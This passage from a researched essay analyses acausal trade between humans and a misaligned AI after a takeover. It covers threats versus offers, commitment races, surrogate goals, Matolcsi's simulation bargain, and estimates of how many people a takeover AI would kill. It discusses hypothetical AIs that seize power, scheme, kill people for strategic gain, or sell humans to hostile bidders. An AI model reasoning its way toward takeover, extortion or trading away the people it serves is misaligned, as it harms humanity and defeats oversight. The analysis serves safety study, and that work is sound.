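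DTBench's attitude scores also don't show whether an AI would keep the bargain once it knows it has won, which is the question that matters most after a takeover. They compare a model's answers with the recommendations of EDT and CDT, and both theories recommend refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging once the coin has landed tails. A model could agree with EDT on every question and still take everything after learning that it would get nothing in return. Kundu and colleagues' games likewise ended before either player knew what the other had done. Better evidence would come from models that gave up something they wanted after seeing the coin land tails.

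## Threats and hostile bidders

An AI that trades with distant civilisations might also respond to threats, or agree to harm people in exchange for something it values. An agent can trade without being open to extortion only if it can tell offers from threats.

### How an offer differs from a threat

Threats differ from offers in what happens if the target refuses. Refusing an offer leaves the target no worse off than its baseline, meaning what it would have had if the other party had ignored it, whereas if it refuses a threat, the other party makes it worse off than the baseline, even if doing so also leaves that party worse off.

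Suppose a misaligned AI must give up one planet to spare humans. A civilisation could promise the AI ten planets for sparing them, or threaten to destroy ten planets' worth of its paperclips if it doesn't. Either way, the AI does better by nine planets if it spares the humans. An agent that compares only sparing them with not sparing them will therefore treat the offer and the threat alike. Compared with being left alone, however, the AI gains nine planets by accepting the offer and loses one by giving in to the threat.

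Other civilisations decide whether to threaten the AI or make it an offer by predicting how it will respond. If 100 civilisations could each threaten it and demand one planet, it would lose 100 planets by always giving in, but if it never gave in, it would lose nothing to civilisations that make only threats they expect to work. By contrast, a reputation for accepting offers attracts more offers.

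### Why an LDT agent would refuse threats

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares applies this reasoning to a hypothetical AI that cares only about its own sensory rewards. Humans who survive in a small fraction of branches plan to create huge numbers of copies of the AI and give them a reward of zero if they betray humanity. Soares calls this a threat because the humans would use their own resources to make the AI worse off. An AI that gives in to threats gets threatened and ends up with many copies that average a reward of 0.5, while one that refuses will very probably have a single copy with a reward of 1.

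The humans might create the copies anyway, and then refusing would lower the AI's average reward. Soares replies that to punish only the AIs that refuse, the humans must work out which ones would refuse. Once they know that this AI would, punishing it uses up resources and achieves nothing. If they made the threat only because it might work, they no longer have a reason to carry it out. The AI can foresee this, so such a threat gives it no reason to comply.

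Some civilisations might carry out their threats even if the AI refuses, from stubbornness or bad reasoning. Let m be the fraction of the 100 civilisations that would do so. If each punishment destroys ten planets, the AI loses 1,000m planets by refusing and 100 by giving in, so refusing is better when m is below 10%.

But m may depend on what the AI does. If it gave in to stubborn threateners, other agents would have a reason to make themselves stubborn and hide that they had done so on purpose. Soares therefore suspects, though less confidently, that the AI should refuse even a species that evolved to be vindictive, because others could pretend to have evolved that way. He allows that an LDT agent could give in if nothing it might ever meet would respond by faking stubbornness. The argument is strong against threateners who calculate, but against others it relies on a guess about what other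 agents exist.

### The 2010 objection to Nelson's plan

In 2010, a LessWrong user objected to Nelson's plan to switch off simulated rogue AIs that destroy their humans. The user argued that a rogue AI could make itself unable to understand such threats before it first looked at the outside world. The friendly AI has to simulate the rogue AI to carry out Nelson's promise, and it will find that the rogue AI has already made itself unable to respond, so switching it off achieves nothing. The objection applies even though Nelson seems to move first, having made his promise long before the AI existed.

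Someone replied that the plan is certain to fail only if every AI ignores threats from all agents, including those it considers irrational, and if every simulation meant to deter an AI counts as a threat. Nelson had claimed only a small chance of success, so his plan only needs to work on some AIs. The objection also assumes that the AI can change itself before it learns about the world. An AI trained on human writing would learn about plans like Nelson's while its goals were still forming, though it might later decide to ignore them.

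Nelson had already described something similar in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), a page on his blog that lists things that could make an AI "deterrence-proof". The AI might destroy the world before considering whether it was in a simulation, or its makers might program it to assume that its world was real. It might also have the goal of never being manipulated by rewards or punishments, even when responding to them would help it achieve its other goals.

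The page also discusses a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which Dr Evil must decide whether to give up his plans in case he is a duplicate who will be tortured if he doesn't. Elga wasn't entirely comfortable with his conclusion that a rational Dr Evil should let himself be deterred. Nelson doubted that Elga would give in if he were in that position.

An AI that ignored all rewards and punishments would be safe from threats but would also miss every good offer. It would do better to refuse threats and accept offers, if it could tell them apart. Other LessWrong users reworked Nelson's plan as cooperation between friendly and rogue AIs that simulate each other, so that no AI gains by moving first. The 2010 objection has little force against that version, because an AI that made itself unable to understand the deal would only lose the deal's benefits.

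### Matolcsi's terms for an AI that wants to survive

It can be hard to tell whether a proposal is an offer or a threat. One difficult case is the terms that *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* proposes for a simulated AI that mainly wants to survive. The AI's chance of survival is 100% if it hands power to an aligned successor, 50% if it only spares Earth, and at most 25% if it does neither. The AI may build the successor to protect its predecessor.

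The table shows how these terms change the AI's chance of survival, in percentage points, compared with two possible baselines.

| What the AI does | Baseline: nobody simulates it | Baseline: the simulators leave it running |
|---|---|---|
| Hands over power | +100 | 0 |
| Only spares Earth | +50 | −50 |
| Does neither | +25 at most | −75 or worse |

If the simulators would otherwise never have created the AI, even a 25% chance of survival is a gain for it, so the terms are an offer. Matolcsi intended this, partly so that nobody could call his terms a threat.

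But the simulators might have created the AI for some other purpose, or might believe they owe continued life to any mind they create. They would then leave the AI running if they ignored it, and the terms would cut its chance of survival by at least three-quarters if it didn't cooperate. This is closer to a threat, although switching off the AI would save the simulators resources instead of using them up, as carrying out an ordinary threat does.

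Whether the simulations are a threat also depends on whether the AI cares about how many of its copies survive or about its own chance of survival. Suppose there are one real AI and nine simulated copies, and none of them can tell which it is. Without the simulations, there would be one AI and it would survive. If all ten refuse to cooperate and the simulators give each simulated copy the full 25% chance of survival, an average of 3.25 survive. This is a gain for an AI that wants as many copies as possible to survive, but an AI that cares about its own chance of survival sees it fall from 100% to 32.5% and can raise it only by cooperating. The second AI has good reason to treat the simulations as a threat and ignore them.

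Even the baseline of never existing doesn't help with an AI that is always miserable, because such an AI is worse off for having been created. Matolcsi thinks it might see the creation of others like it as a threat and refuse to give in.

A commenter warned that fooling young superintelligences would probably provoke retaliation from mature ones. Matolcsi replied that he wasn't trying to fool them. He admitted that his survival terms come closest to fooling them, because an AI with similar offers from others would probably be unwise to give humans everything.

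Matolcsi adds a rule for AIs that choose not to scheme and let humans train them to be aligned. The simulators would save such an AI's code from before its values changed, revive it outside the simulation, and reward it at least as well as one that took over and then handed power back. Otherwise an AI might do better by taking over than by cooperating from the start.

### Buyers who would harm humans

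An AI that refuses every threat might still accept a trade that involves harming humans. The trade makes the AI better off, so the AI would see it as an offer rather than a threat, and the humans have no say in it. Dai raised this danger in a comment on Soares's post, noting that besides kind aliens, others "whose morality is scary" might also try to influence what happens to human bodies and minds. Soares had asked what would happen if the aliens were very probably not nice. In his exchange with Matolcsi, he suggested that some trading partners might twist people to fit their own ideas of what creatures should be like.

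Stored brain scans would be especially easy to misuse because an AI could sell one copy to a kind buyer and another to a cruel one. If one buyer in 100 is cruel and the AI sells to 500 buyers, the chance that at least one is cruel is over 99%. To prevent this, a kind buyer would have to pay the AI to delete every other copy and then verify the deletion. An AI can't sell a living population twice, but the highest bidder might still be hostile. If kind aliens would pay 10 planets to keep humans free and other aliens would pay 20 to keep them captive, a paperclipper would accept the larger offer.

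Humans could therefore be worse off with acausal bargaining than without it. Suffering terribly could be worse for them than extinction. If extinction has a value of 0, rescue 1, and terrible suffering −k, then bargaining that leads to rescue with probability g and to terrible suffering with probability h is better than extinction only when g is greater than kh. If g is 10% and h is 1%, k must be below 10. Someone who thought the suffering was 50 times as bad as rescue was good would prefer that nobody bargained.

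Nobody knows the values of g and h. Civilisations that once feared their own AIs have an obvious motive for rescuing others, and it is harder to see why many would trade for the chance to torment a species they had never met. But a bidder that isn't cruel might still want people for experiments, or for some other purpose in which their welfare didn't matter.

Caring about defeated humans also makes successful humans easier to threaten. A paperclipper that knew they would pay to save Earth might threaten to torture its captives unless they paid more. Whether an offer is a trade or a threat depends on what the paperclipper would do if it expected no payment. It would kill the captives for their atoms, so paying it to spare them is a trade. Demanding payment not to torture them is a threat, because it has no use for torture except to influence the payers. A civilisation could accept the trade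 and refuse the threat, but it would have to keep refusing even if it believed that the AI would carry out the threat.

One participant in an online discussion pointed out that people are easier to threaten when they are unsure what they value. A convinced total utilitarian could refuse a demand for ten planets and use the planets to create enough happy people to outweigh the threatened suffering. Someone who suspects that no amount of happiness can outweigh torture can't answer the threat this way.

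*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, describes how such a threat might arise. In 2050, successful humans simulate alternative histories and find that a paperclipper wins in half of them. The paperclipper tells its simulators that it will one day simulate them, and will torture them if they haven't made enough paperclips. Switching it off doesn't help, because others like it exist in other branches. The humans check its code, confirm that it would carry out the threat, and give in. It then demands that they sterilise everyone and turn all their matter into paperclips.

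The post recommends that, before running simulations like these, humans bind themselves to refuse all threats and to respond to any harm by doing half as much harm in return. Matolcsi's simulators would need some such protection, because they have to study misaligned AIs to know which ones to reward. But retaliation could do great harm if the other side had made a similar commitment.

### Commitment races

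A commitment race begins when each party tries to bind itself before it learns what the other has done. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo 2019) argues that this can happen among consequentialist agents, which choose only by expected consequences and don't care whether someone maliciously created the incentives they face. Kokotajlo calls them bullies because they make threats whenever they expect to profit, and cowards because they give in to any credible threat unless doing so would hurt their reputation too much.

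The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do this, they crash. Suppose a driver gets 3 for driving straight when the other swerves, 0 for swerving when the other drives straight, 1 if both swerve, and −10 if they crash. Driving straight is then better if the chance that the other driver will swerve is above five-sixths. If both drivers put that chance at 90%, both commit to driving straight and crash.

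Which agent moves first depends on the order in which the agents learn about each other, not on clock time. An agent that works out another's commitment before making its own decision may have to adapt to that commitment, even if the other agent lives later. Acausal bargaining increases the pressure to commit early, because agents that predict each other's thoughts can't bluff. An agent that adopts updatelessness in effect makes many commitments at once, perhaps before thinking carefully about any of them.

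Even agents that want to be fair may end up fighting. Kokotajlo describes two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying but define it by different bargaining rules. The first uses the Nash solution, which Treutlein also favours, and the second uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Suppose they are dividing one unit of resources, and the first AI values its share in proportion to its size, while the second values its share at the square root of its size. The Nash solution gives the first AI 66.7%, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the second 38.2%. If each insists on the share its own rule gives it, their demands exceed the total by about 5%, and they could go to war over the difference.

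This danger would affect an aligned AI too. Kokotajlo writes that if it fought agents with other values across the multiverse, humans would wish they had built a paperclip maximiser instead. He isn't certain the problem is big, and in later comments he was optimistic overall. He noted that most people would pay a ransom for someone they loved, yet kidnapping is not a major problem because governments suppress it. AIs that share a planet might set up something like a government, but it is harder to see who would enforce rules between civilisations that can't affect each other.

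The 2025 LessWrong post disputes that agents have to hurry. It argues that they can think for as long as they like before committing, provided they don't examine the other side's commitments or become too complicated for the other side to simulate. Its author later doubted this, because an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately while thinking about what to do.

### Remedies and their limits

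A common proposal is to make a fair demand and reject unfair ones. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that this prevents conflict only if nearly everyone settles on compatible demands, or if the other side adapts to one's demand. An agent that refuses to adapt to others can't be confident that they will adapt to it. Updatelessness doesn't solve the problem, because two updateless agents that avoid learning each other's demands still face a game of Chicken and may disagree about how likely each is to back down. The post nevertheless predicts that smart agents will avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases.

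Yudkowsky has suggested a way to make disagreement less destructive. Each side starts with the bargain it thinks is fair, say 100 units each, and also accepts slightly worse bargains in which both sides get less, such as 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. The two sides can then reach a bargain they both accept, and neither gains by starting with a greedier idea of fairness. But one side may refuse to take part. For example, a misaligned AI that expects an aligned AI to back down might fear that agreeing would encourage the aligned AI to ask for more. The aligned AI could promise not to, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved if the misaligned AI had refused.

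The 2025 LessWrong post proposes a rule for sharing a pie when both sides have already committed. A party that demands 51% destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point its own share falls below 51%. If both demand 51% and follow the rule, each ends with 47%. If both demand 60%, each ends with 20%, and if both demand two-thirds, nothing is left. The rule therefore prevents disaster only when the disagreement is small.

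Its author then found a potentially fatal flaw. An agent following the rule might do better by adding an exception for opponents who bound themselves to an extreme demand before they could know about the exception. Giving in to these opponents wouldn't encourage imitators, because the exception would apply only to agents that hadn't foreseen it. But if many agents added it, committing early and without much thought could be a good strategy after all.

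In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* took a different approach, based on changing how agents bargain so that all of them are better off, whatever strategies they began with. Such a change, called a safe Pareto improvement, reduces the damage from conflict without requiring agreement on what is fair. In one example, two AIs negotiating over a successor's values demand 50% and 80%. If they fail to agree, one will attempt a takeover and the other will trigger a doomsday device. They could keep the same demands but agree that, if negotiations fail, both will attempt a takeover and neither will use a doomsday device.

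Another method is to adopt a surrogate goal, which gives threateners a less harmful target. A civilisation that cared about people could make itself care equally about a stock of worthless tokens. It would then give in to threats against the tokens as often as it would have given in to threats against people. If destroying the tokens also took fewer resources than hurting people, a threatener would have reason to target the tokens, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat.

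An agent that expects conflict to do less damage may demand more, so others will agree to these methods only if they can rule this out. An agent arguably has to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments. Developers might also accidentally prevent an AI from adopting such a goal, for example by forbidding it to change its values without human approval. Nobody could give that approval if a war between AIs had killed everyone. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, though not with overwhelming confidence. It has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about them.

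A surrogate goal could protect defeated humans if the civilisations that care about them adopted it before the AI made any threats. It would not stop a hostile bidder, who can outbid those civilisations without threatening anyone.

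## What humans would receive, and what can be done beforehand

If an AI honors the trade, humans might receive anything from stored brain scans to a sizeable share of the reachable universe. Even in the better outcomes, the AI may first kill a large part of humanity, because an offer big enough to make it save a planet may be far too small to change how it takes over.

### From stored minds to a share of the universe

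The least that humans would receive is to have their minds stored, which Soares thinks an AI might do in case a buyer turns up. What happens to those people then depends on the buyer, who might run several copies of the same person, wait billions of years before running any, or alter them first. Soares expects most versions of this outcome to include a step that most people would call death. Greenblatt counts a stored mind that nobody ever runs as dead, but he expects an AI that has stored minds to run some of them if it has any reason to, because running them takes so few resources.

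An AI that ran the minds in a simulated habitat would give humans somewhat more. In the post on Redwood Research's blog, Greenblatt counts an upload as survival only if the person consents to it or would be fine with it on reflection. A commenter replied that consent might mean little, because the AI could leave people to choose between dying, living in some limited way on Earth, and living a thousand times better as an upload. Most might choose the upload and still consider it closer to death than to survival. Another commenter suspected that many religious people would prefer an ordinary death to being uploaded and traded to an alien zoo.

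People could also keep their bodies but lose the Earth. Greenblatt describes an AI that boils the oceans while humans live on in a shelter. The AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause while it moved everyone in, and then resume expanding.

Matolcsi asks for Earth for at least a billion years, so that the next generation can grow up, have children and keep improving the planet. But the AI would stay as a guard, and people would have no way to remove it.

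Giving humans a whole star system as well as Earth might require the AI to give up little more than sparing Earth alone. Greenblatt thinks a patient AI loses most by holding back early on, so giving humans a star a few decades later would make almost no difference to it. One of Matolcsi's commenters would let the AI dismantle Earth at once, keep everyone in a simulation or a space station weighing about a trillion tons, and turn another planet into a new Earth after a few thousand years. In return, he would ask for a millionth of all the AI's resources, which is at least 10^15 stars. Humans would receive far more than Earth, but this would disappoint anyone who wanted the original planet to survive.

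Of the things humans might receive, a sizeable share of the universe is the least likely. It would require either something like the insurance described earlier, between an AI with linear returns and humans with diminishing returns, or an AI that wanted only to survive and was willing to hand power to an aligned successor.

### Whether the AI could know what to deliver

Soares argues in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that specifying what humans really want is an unsolved part of the alignment problem. An AI that agreed to give humans good things might therefore give them something they would hate.

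Matolcsi thinks his proposal mostly avoids this difficulty. During training, an AI learns to predict which actions its human raters will approve of. If it thinks it may be in a simulation, it similarly has to predict what the simulators will reward. This is harder because the AI has never dealt with them, but he considers it an ordinary prediction problem. He also wants the deal in order to save lives, so he doesn't need the AI to make the best possible use of Earth.

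To make the prediction easier, he published a list of what he would give. An AI that left humans alone would get ten planets, minus an amount proportional to the number of people it killed while taking over. He would still give two planets if it permanently left some human population alive and free. He would also give two, but no more, if it killed everyone physically but ran their uploads, provided his own superintelligent advisers confirmed that the uploads had experiences like those of the originals. He would add up to ten planets for improvements that he approved of and that the people on Earth didn't really mind, such as ending animal suffering in a way that doesn't bother humans much.

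This seems a good answer to Soares as far as the AI's knowledge goes, since an AI able to take over the world should understand the difference between leaving people alone and filling Earth with smiling puppets. The usual worry is that it would understand but not care, and the trade is meant to give it a reason to care. Trade also has an advantage over an AI's own slight kindness. One reader of Greenblatt's post expected that any concern for humans in an AI's goals would nearly always take a form such as crude simulated people who praise the AI all day. A trading partner who checks what the AI delivers can refuse to give anything in return for that.

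The AI will choose whichever option gains it the most, so the offers have to reflect how much it gives up for each. Suppose that keeping Earth habitable loses the AI a billionth of the reachable universe, that keeping everyone as uploads loses it a trillionth, and that humans win as often as they lose. The humans who win offer a share x of their own universe for Earth and, like Matolcsi, a fifth as much for uploads. The AI prefers to spare Earth only if the extra 0.8x it receives is greater than the difference between the two losses, so x must be at least 1.25 parts in a billion. If x is between 5 parts in a trillion and 1.25 parts in a billion, the AI does best by uploading everyone. Winners who wanted people to keep living on Earth would have to offer much more for that or nothing for uploads, and offering nothing for uploads would risk getting neither.

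Soares's objection applies more strongly to larger deliveries. People on Earth can decide for themselves how to live, so the AI only has to leave them alone. An AI that used a billion galaxies for human benefit would have to decide what counted as a benefit, unless it handed the galaxies over to humans.

### What one spared planet is worth

The table shows how much humanity recovers, on three views, if it keeps only Earth or if it receives a larger gift. On the first two views, a value of 1 means humans control the whole reachable universe. On the third, it means everyone now alive continues to live in freedom.

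| View | Earth spared, everyone survives | Earth spared after half of humanity dies | A billionth of the reachable universe, everyone survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value is linear in resources | at most 10^−21 | almost the same | 10^−9 |
| Value levels off | 0.1 | almost the same | almost 1 |
| Concern for people now alive | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the first row, Earth is one star system out of at least 10^21. The second row values x star systems at x/(x + 9), so one system is worth a tenth of the upper limit. The 9 is arbitrary, and replacing it with a million would reduce Earth's value to about a millionth of that limit. The death of half of humanity would halve the value in the third row, but it would hardly change the value in the first two because the population could recover within a tiny fraction of a billion years.

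Matolcsi is drawn to both the first view and the third. He calls keeping only Earth a huge tragedy, but he still wants to save it. A commenter doubted that any consistent set of values would justify exactly what he asks for. Someone who wants at least one Earth to continue already gets that if humans succeed anywhere, while someone who wants as many Earths as possible should ask for more than one per AI, and for longer than a billion years. Another commenter said that if successful humans were willing to recreate the victims themselves, they would only need to ask the AI to make the killing painless and instantaneous.

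Matolcsi conceded that the first of these commenters was probably right. He compared his moral views to a parliament in which the ordinary wish that people not die still holds far more than one seat in a hundred million. He expects every moral theory to turn out somewhat incoherent. That is a reasonable defence of offering a small share of his resources, since it commits him to no more than that. It also means that acausal trade is worth most to people who care about those now alive, and these people have the most to lose if the AI kills half of humanity before it starts to honour the bargain.

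### Routes to death that a small payment leaves open

Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research, which he calls low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, describes three ways people might die after a misaligned AI takes over. He defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, other than through deals with humans that they largely keep. He defines extinction as the takeover causing every human in this universe to die within 300 years. Death includes changes made to a person without informed consent that the person would consider about as bad as dying. The percentages in the table assume that a takeover happens.

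| Route | Chance of extinction | Other deaths | Does a slight motive to spare humans help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die, including the cases of extinction | Yes, in most cases |
| The AI wants to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance that many people die | Very little |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 25% of people on average, on the same condition | Very little |

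An AI that didn't care about humans might kill them as a by-product of industrial expansion, by boiling the oceans, taking apart the biosphere for energy and materials, or dismantling the planet. By the estimates given earlier, it could avoid this by giving up less than a billionth of its resources, so a very weak motive might be enough. Greenblatt gives about an 85% chance that an AI has such a motive, whether from its own preferences or from trade, and about a 20% chance that the motive isn't enough. The AI may be impatient, for example, or in a race with other AIs. It might also never get round to sparing people. Human organisations are bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to their other work, and he thinks a very capable AI could have the same failing, though he considers this unlikely.

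Together these figures give about a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough. The AI might also care much more than slightly, or not want to expand quickly, so Greenblatt's final estimate is a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people.

An AI might also want humans dead or changed. Humans feature prominently in an AI's training, so it could end up with specific preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely to matter much, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people now alive. If it did strongly want humans dead or changed, a slight motive to spare them wouldn't outweigh that.

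A small payment does least to prevent deaths from the takeover itself. The AI might kill people to make its victory more certain or to hold on to power afterwards, and failed attempts by other AIs could kill many more. Suppose humans who keep control would pay an AI one part in 10 million of their universe, the share Matolcsi thinks they could easily set aside, but would pay nothing if it killed everyone. If humans win as often as they lose, the AI does better by killing everyone whenever this raises its own chance of winning the universe by more than one in 10 million. If they offer only ten planets, the threshold falls to about one in 10^20.

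Matolcsi accepts this. He thinks an AI that believed in the bargain would not bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but his offer would not stop it from bombing the United States if that brought it closer to world domination. It would still prefer to kill fewer people if that did not reduce its chances of taking over.

Nobody knows how often killing would help the AI. One of Greenblatt's readers thought that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would fear missile strikes, sabotage and rival AIs, and could simplify the rest of its plan by releasing an engineered virus. Greenblatt replied that human coups are surprisingly bloodless, and that an AI that started killing early might provoke a stronger response than one that gained power gradually. Other readers answered that people who stage a coup want a population to rule, whereas an AI with enough robots would not need one. This objection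 weakens the comparison with coups, but an AI that still depended on human workers or allies would have another reason for restraint.

### Estimates of how many would die

Greenblatt combines the three routes and estimates about a 25% chance of human extinction, given a takeover. If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. Together, these estimates imply that about 50% of people now alive would die in expectation. In an earlier online comment, he gave higher probabilities, then revised them to about a 40% chance that the AI kills more than half of humanity and a 20% chance that it kills more than 99%.

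Christiano's best-known figure is similar, but it is for the chance that billions of people die if AI takes over. He put this at about 50% in a statement that Matolcsi quoted in 2024. He has also used 50% for the chance that a misaligned AI kills everyone, which is twice Greenblatt's figure for extinction. His estimate covers several causes besides indifference, including conflict during the takeover, AIs that care a little but fail to coordinate, and spiteful AIs.

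In 2026 Levin, a critic who otherwise thinks highly of Greenblatt's work, argued that probably either almost everyone or almost no one would die. He gave a 29% chance that humans go extinct or that a tiny number survive in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures do not assume a takeover. If there is one, he expects about 89% of people to die.

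Levin's main reason is that humans would resist desperately if they saw that the oceans were about to boil, and they would either defeat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also points out that hospitals, armies and power grids limit the damage from a disaster until they fail, after which deaths can rise very quickly. He compares the range of possible outcomes to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

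Levin's argument about extremes does not by itself conflict with Greenblatt's average, since an even chance of losing everyone or no one also gives 50%. They disagree about how often a takeover ends at the bad extreme. Levin's figure of 89% follows if half of humanity dies in the middle cases and none of the cases in his 63% involves a takeover. If he reached it this way, he gave no weight to a takeover that kills almost nobody, which Greenblatt considers possible. Levin's analogy with aircraft doesn't show that such a takeover is rare, though he may still be right that it is.

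None of these writers gives a separate number for acausal trade, though Greenblatt comes closest. In replies to readers, he put the chance that an AI is slightly kind in itself at roughly 50%, and guessed that about 60% of his hope for a slight motive came from trade and 40% from kindness. If trade contributed nothing, the 85% in his calculation would fall to 50%. With the same 20% allowance for failure, the chance that a slight motive saves people from industrial expansion would fall from 68% to 40%, so trade adds up to 28 percentage points. Acausal trade in the narrow sense accounts for only part of this, because Greenblatt's category also includes ECL and ordinary trade with aliens the AI meets.

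The reader of Redwood Research's post who gave trade with luckier human branches a 1% chance also gave 1% to kindness learned in training and 5–10% to all trade with aliens, causal and acausal. He thought the total chance that an AI would care even a little was at most 10–15%. Replacing the 85% in Greenblatt's calculation with 12.5%, the midpoint of that range, would leave only a 10% chance that an AI has a slight motive to save people and that this motive is enough. The reader and Greenblatt agree that saving people would take very little, so they disagree almost entirely about whether an AI would have any reason to do it.

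Christiano does not say how much of his hope rests on ECL and how much on acausal trade, and on Levin's estimate neither is likely to help much. Levin doubts that a rogue AI would calculate what it would lose by sparing humans, because present models that defy people often seem to have slipped into a deluded or malicious persona. Such an AI might kill everyone even against its own interests.

### Pledges, published proposals and research

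People who want the bargain to succeed could pledge now to carry out their side of it later. Matolcsi softened his own pledge, then asked others who fear AI and are not strict utilitarians to leave a similar promise under his post, which would apply if they ever control whole star systems.

It is unclear what such a promise adds, since it may not bind anyone later. One commenter argued that an AI wouldn't know whether humans would keep the promise, would put the chance at 50%, and would still accept. That is right if the offer is large enough. If the AI puts the chance that humans deliver at v, the smallest offer it would accept is (f/s)C/v, which at 50% is twice what it would be if delivery were certain. A promise that raised v from 50% to 60% would reduce this minimum by a sixth, so it would change the AI's decision only if the offer had been slightly too small before.

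Greenblatt thinks pledging in advance matters only for people who meet two conditions. They must care much less about other branches than about their own, since anyone who cares about all branches equally can decide to hand over resources after succeeding. They must also follow EDT, and so treat their own pledge as evidence that people elsewhere have made one. A CDT agent sees no way to influence what people elsewhere hand over, and a UDT agent would hand over resources without having promised.

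He also notes that pledges might help with a problem of timing. The AI gives up the most by sparing humans during the takeover and just after, when it may not yet be good at predicting what distant civilisations will do. If those civilisations know this, they have no reason to reward its early behaviour, and no trade takes place. A clear and binding commitment could help because the AI would only need to understand it. But civilisations elsewhere would have to make similar commitments, which nobody on Earth can arrange.

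Published proposals might be more useful than pledges. Matolcsi meant his post as evidence for an AI to find, and his list of prices shows what at least one potential payer would want. But he says the idea is natural and that many people have had some form of it, and the more natural it is, the less an AI learns from another example. The post is also better evidence that people propose to pay when they are frightened than that they actually pay once they are safe. An AI that read it would probably also read the comments, including those where Soares and others explain why successful humans might prefer to use their planets for something else.

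Work on how AIs reason about such bargains could matter more, since every version of the trade fails if the AI ignores distant payments. The experiment with Kimi K2.6, in which a few simple games moved a model towards CDT, suggests that developers already influence this without meaning to. If research raised the chance that an AI responds to distant payments from 20% to 40%, it would double the expected protection from trade. No experiment has yet shown that a disposition trained into a current model would last until it, or a successor, could take over. An AI that responds to distant payments might also respond to distant threats and hostile bids, so developers would need a way to encourage the response to payments alone. Soares's question also applies here, because developers who could reliably give an AI such a precise disposition might be able to make it care about humans directly.

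Ordinary alignment work also improves the terms of the trade. If humans succeed in 10% of histories, they have to give up nine planets for each one they save. If they succeed in 11%, they have to give up about 8.1. Habryka concluded that people should try to maximise humanity's control over the future in the usual way, because any control they gain also gives them more to trade with. Matolcsi agreed that working out the details of acausal trade is probably not a top priority. Greenblatt mentions measures that address the deaths trade is least able to prevent. These measures don't stop a takeover in the long run, but they reduce the number of people killed in failed attempts along the way.

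### What to tell the public

Matolcsi ended his post by asking people to stop saying there is a more than 80% chance that AI will kill literally everyone, or to explain why his argument is wrong. He was especially annoyed by those who tell parents that their children will die but would not pledge a billionth of humanity's future resources to prevent it. He thinks they should admit that they care mainly about the rest of the universe. He still thinks there is a fairly high chance of children dying in AI-caused disasters.

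Soares replied that "the AIs will kill us all" is a fair summary, with the caveat that aliens might trade for stored minds. He later said the caveat was unnecessary when explaining the basic danger, because such cases were too exotic and too much like death. Habryka argued that the same reasoning could be used to defend any claim about what AIs will do, since successful humans could trade with AIs elsewhere to get them to do almost anything. For example, if someone wrongly predicted that AI would develop slowly, successful humans could trade for slow development in another branch. He considered it misleading to tell people who had never thought about these ideas that an AI would leave them alone.

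Soares's comparison shows how odd the argument is, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is false, because many people would pay to save Earth and hardly anyone would pay to make an old forecast come true. Greenblatt, who sided with Matolcsi, said he expected these bargains to change what AIs do, so that fewer people would die. Another critic of Soares argued that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about distant galaxies. If near-certain death is not the best estimate, telling people that it is would be deceptive, as it would be for climate campaigners to claim that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone.

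The fear of complacency came up most clearly in an exchange with Christiano. A commenter worried that people told of a 50% chance of death would imagine long, happy lives in the other 50%. They might prefer that gamble to a long halt in AI development, during which they could expect to die of old age. Christiano answered that a 50% chance of being killed was "practically as alarming" as a 95% chance. The commenter thought 95% should be almost twice as alarming. Christiano then guessed that, if humans lose control of the future either way, a 50% chance of dying is about 70% as alarming to a person as a 90% chance. He considered this difference small compared with whether people believe a takeover could happen at all.

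The commenter's worry seems justified for listeners who care only about their own survival, since lowering the estimate from 95% to 50% could reasonably change what they are willing to risk. But that is also a reason to give them the best available estimate. People who care about humanity's long-term future have less reason to change their minds, because a spared Earth is still a tiny fraction of the reachable universe. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says that on typical views, people should act much the same whether 25% or 90% of humanity would die.

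Greenblatt and Habryka nearly agreed on how to describe a takeover. Greenblatt suggested saying that it has a high probability of killing billions and would be a serious and irreversible decision. Habryka objected that this badly understated the loss, since a few billion deaths amount to a few decades of population growth, while a takeover would end humanity's whole future. Greenblatt then added that a takeover would eliminate humanity's control over its future. His amended sentence is consistent with his own, Christiano's and Levin's estimates, and people can accept it whatever they think of acausal trade.
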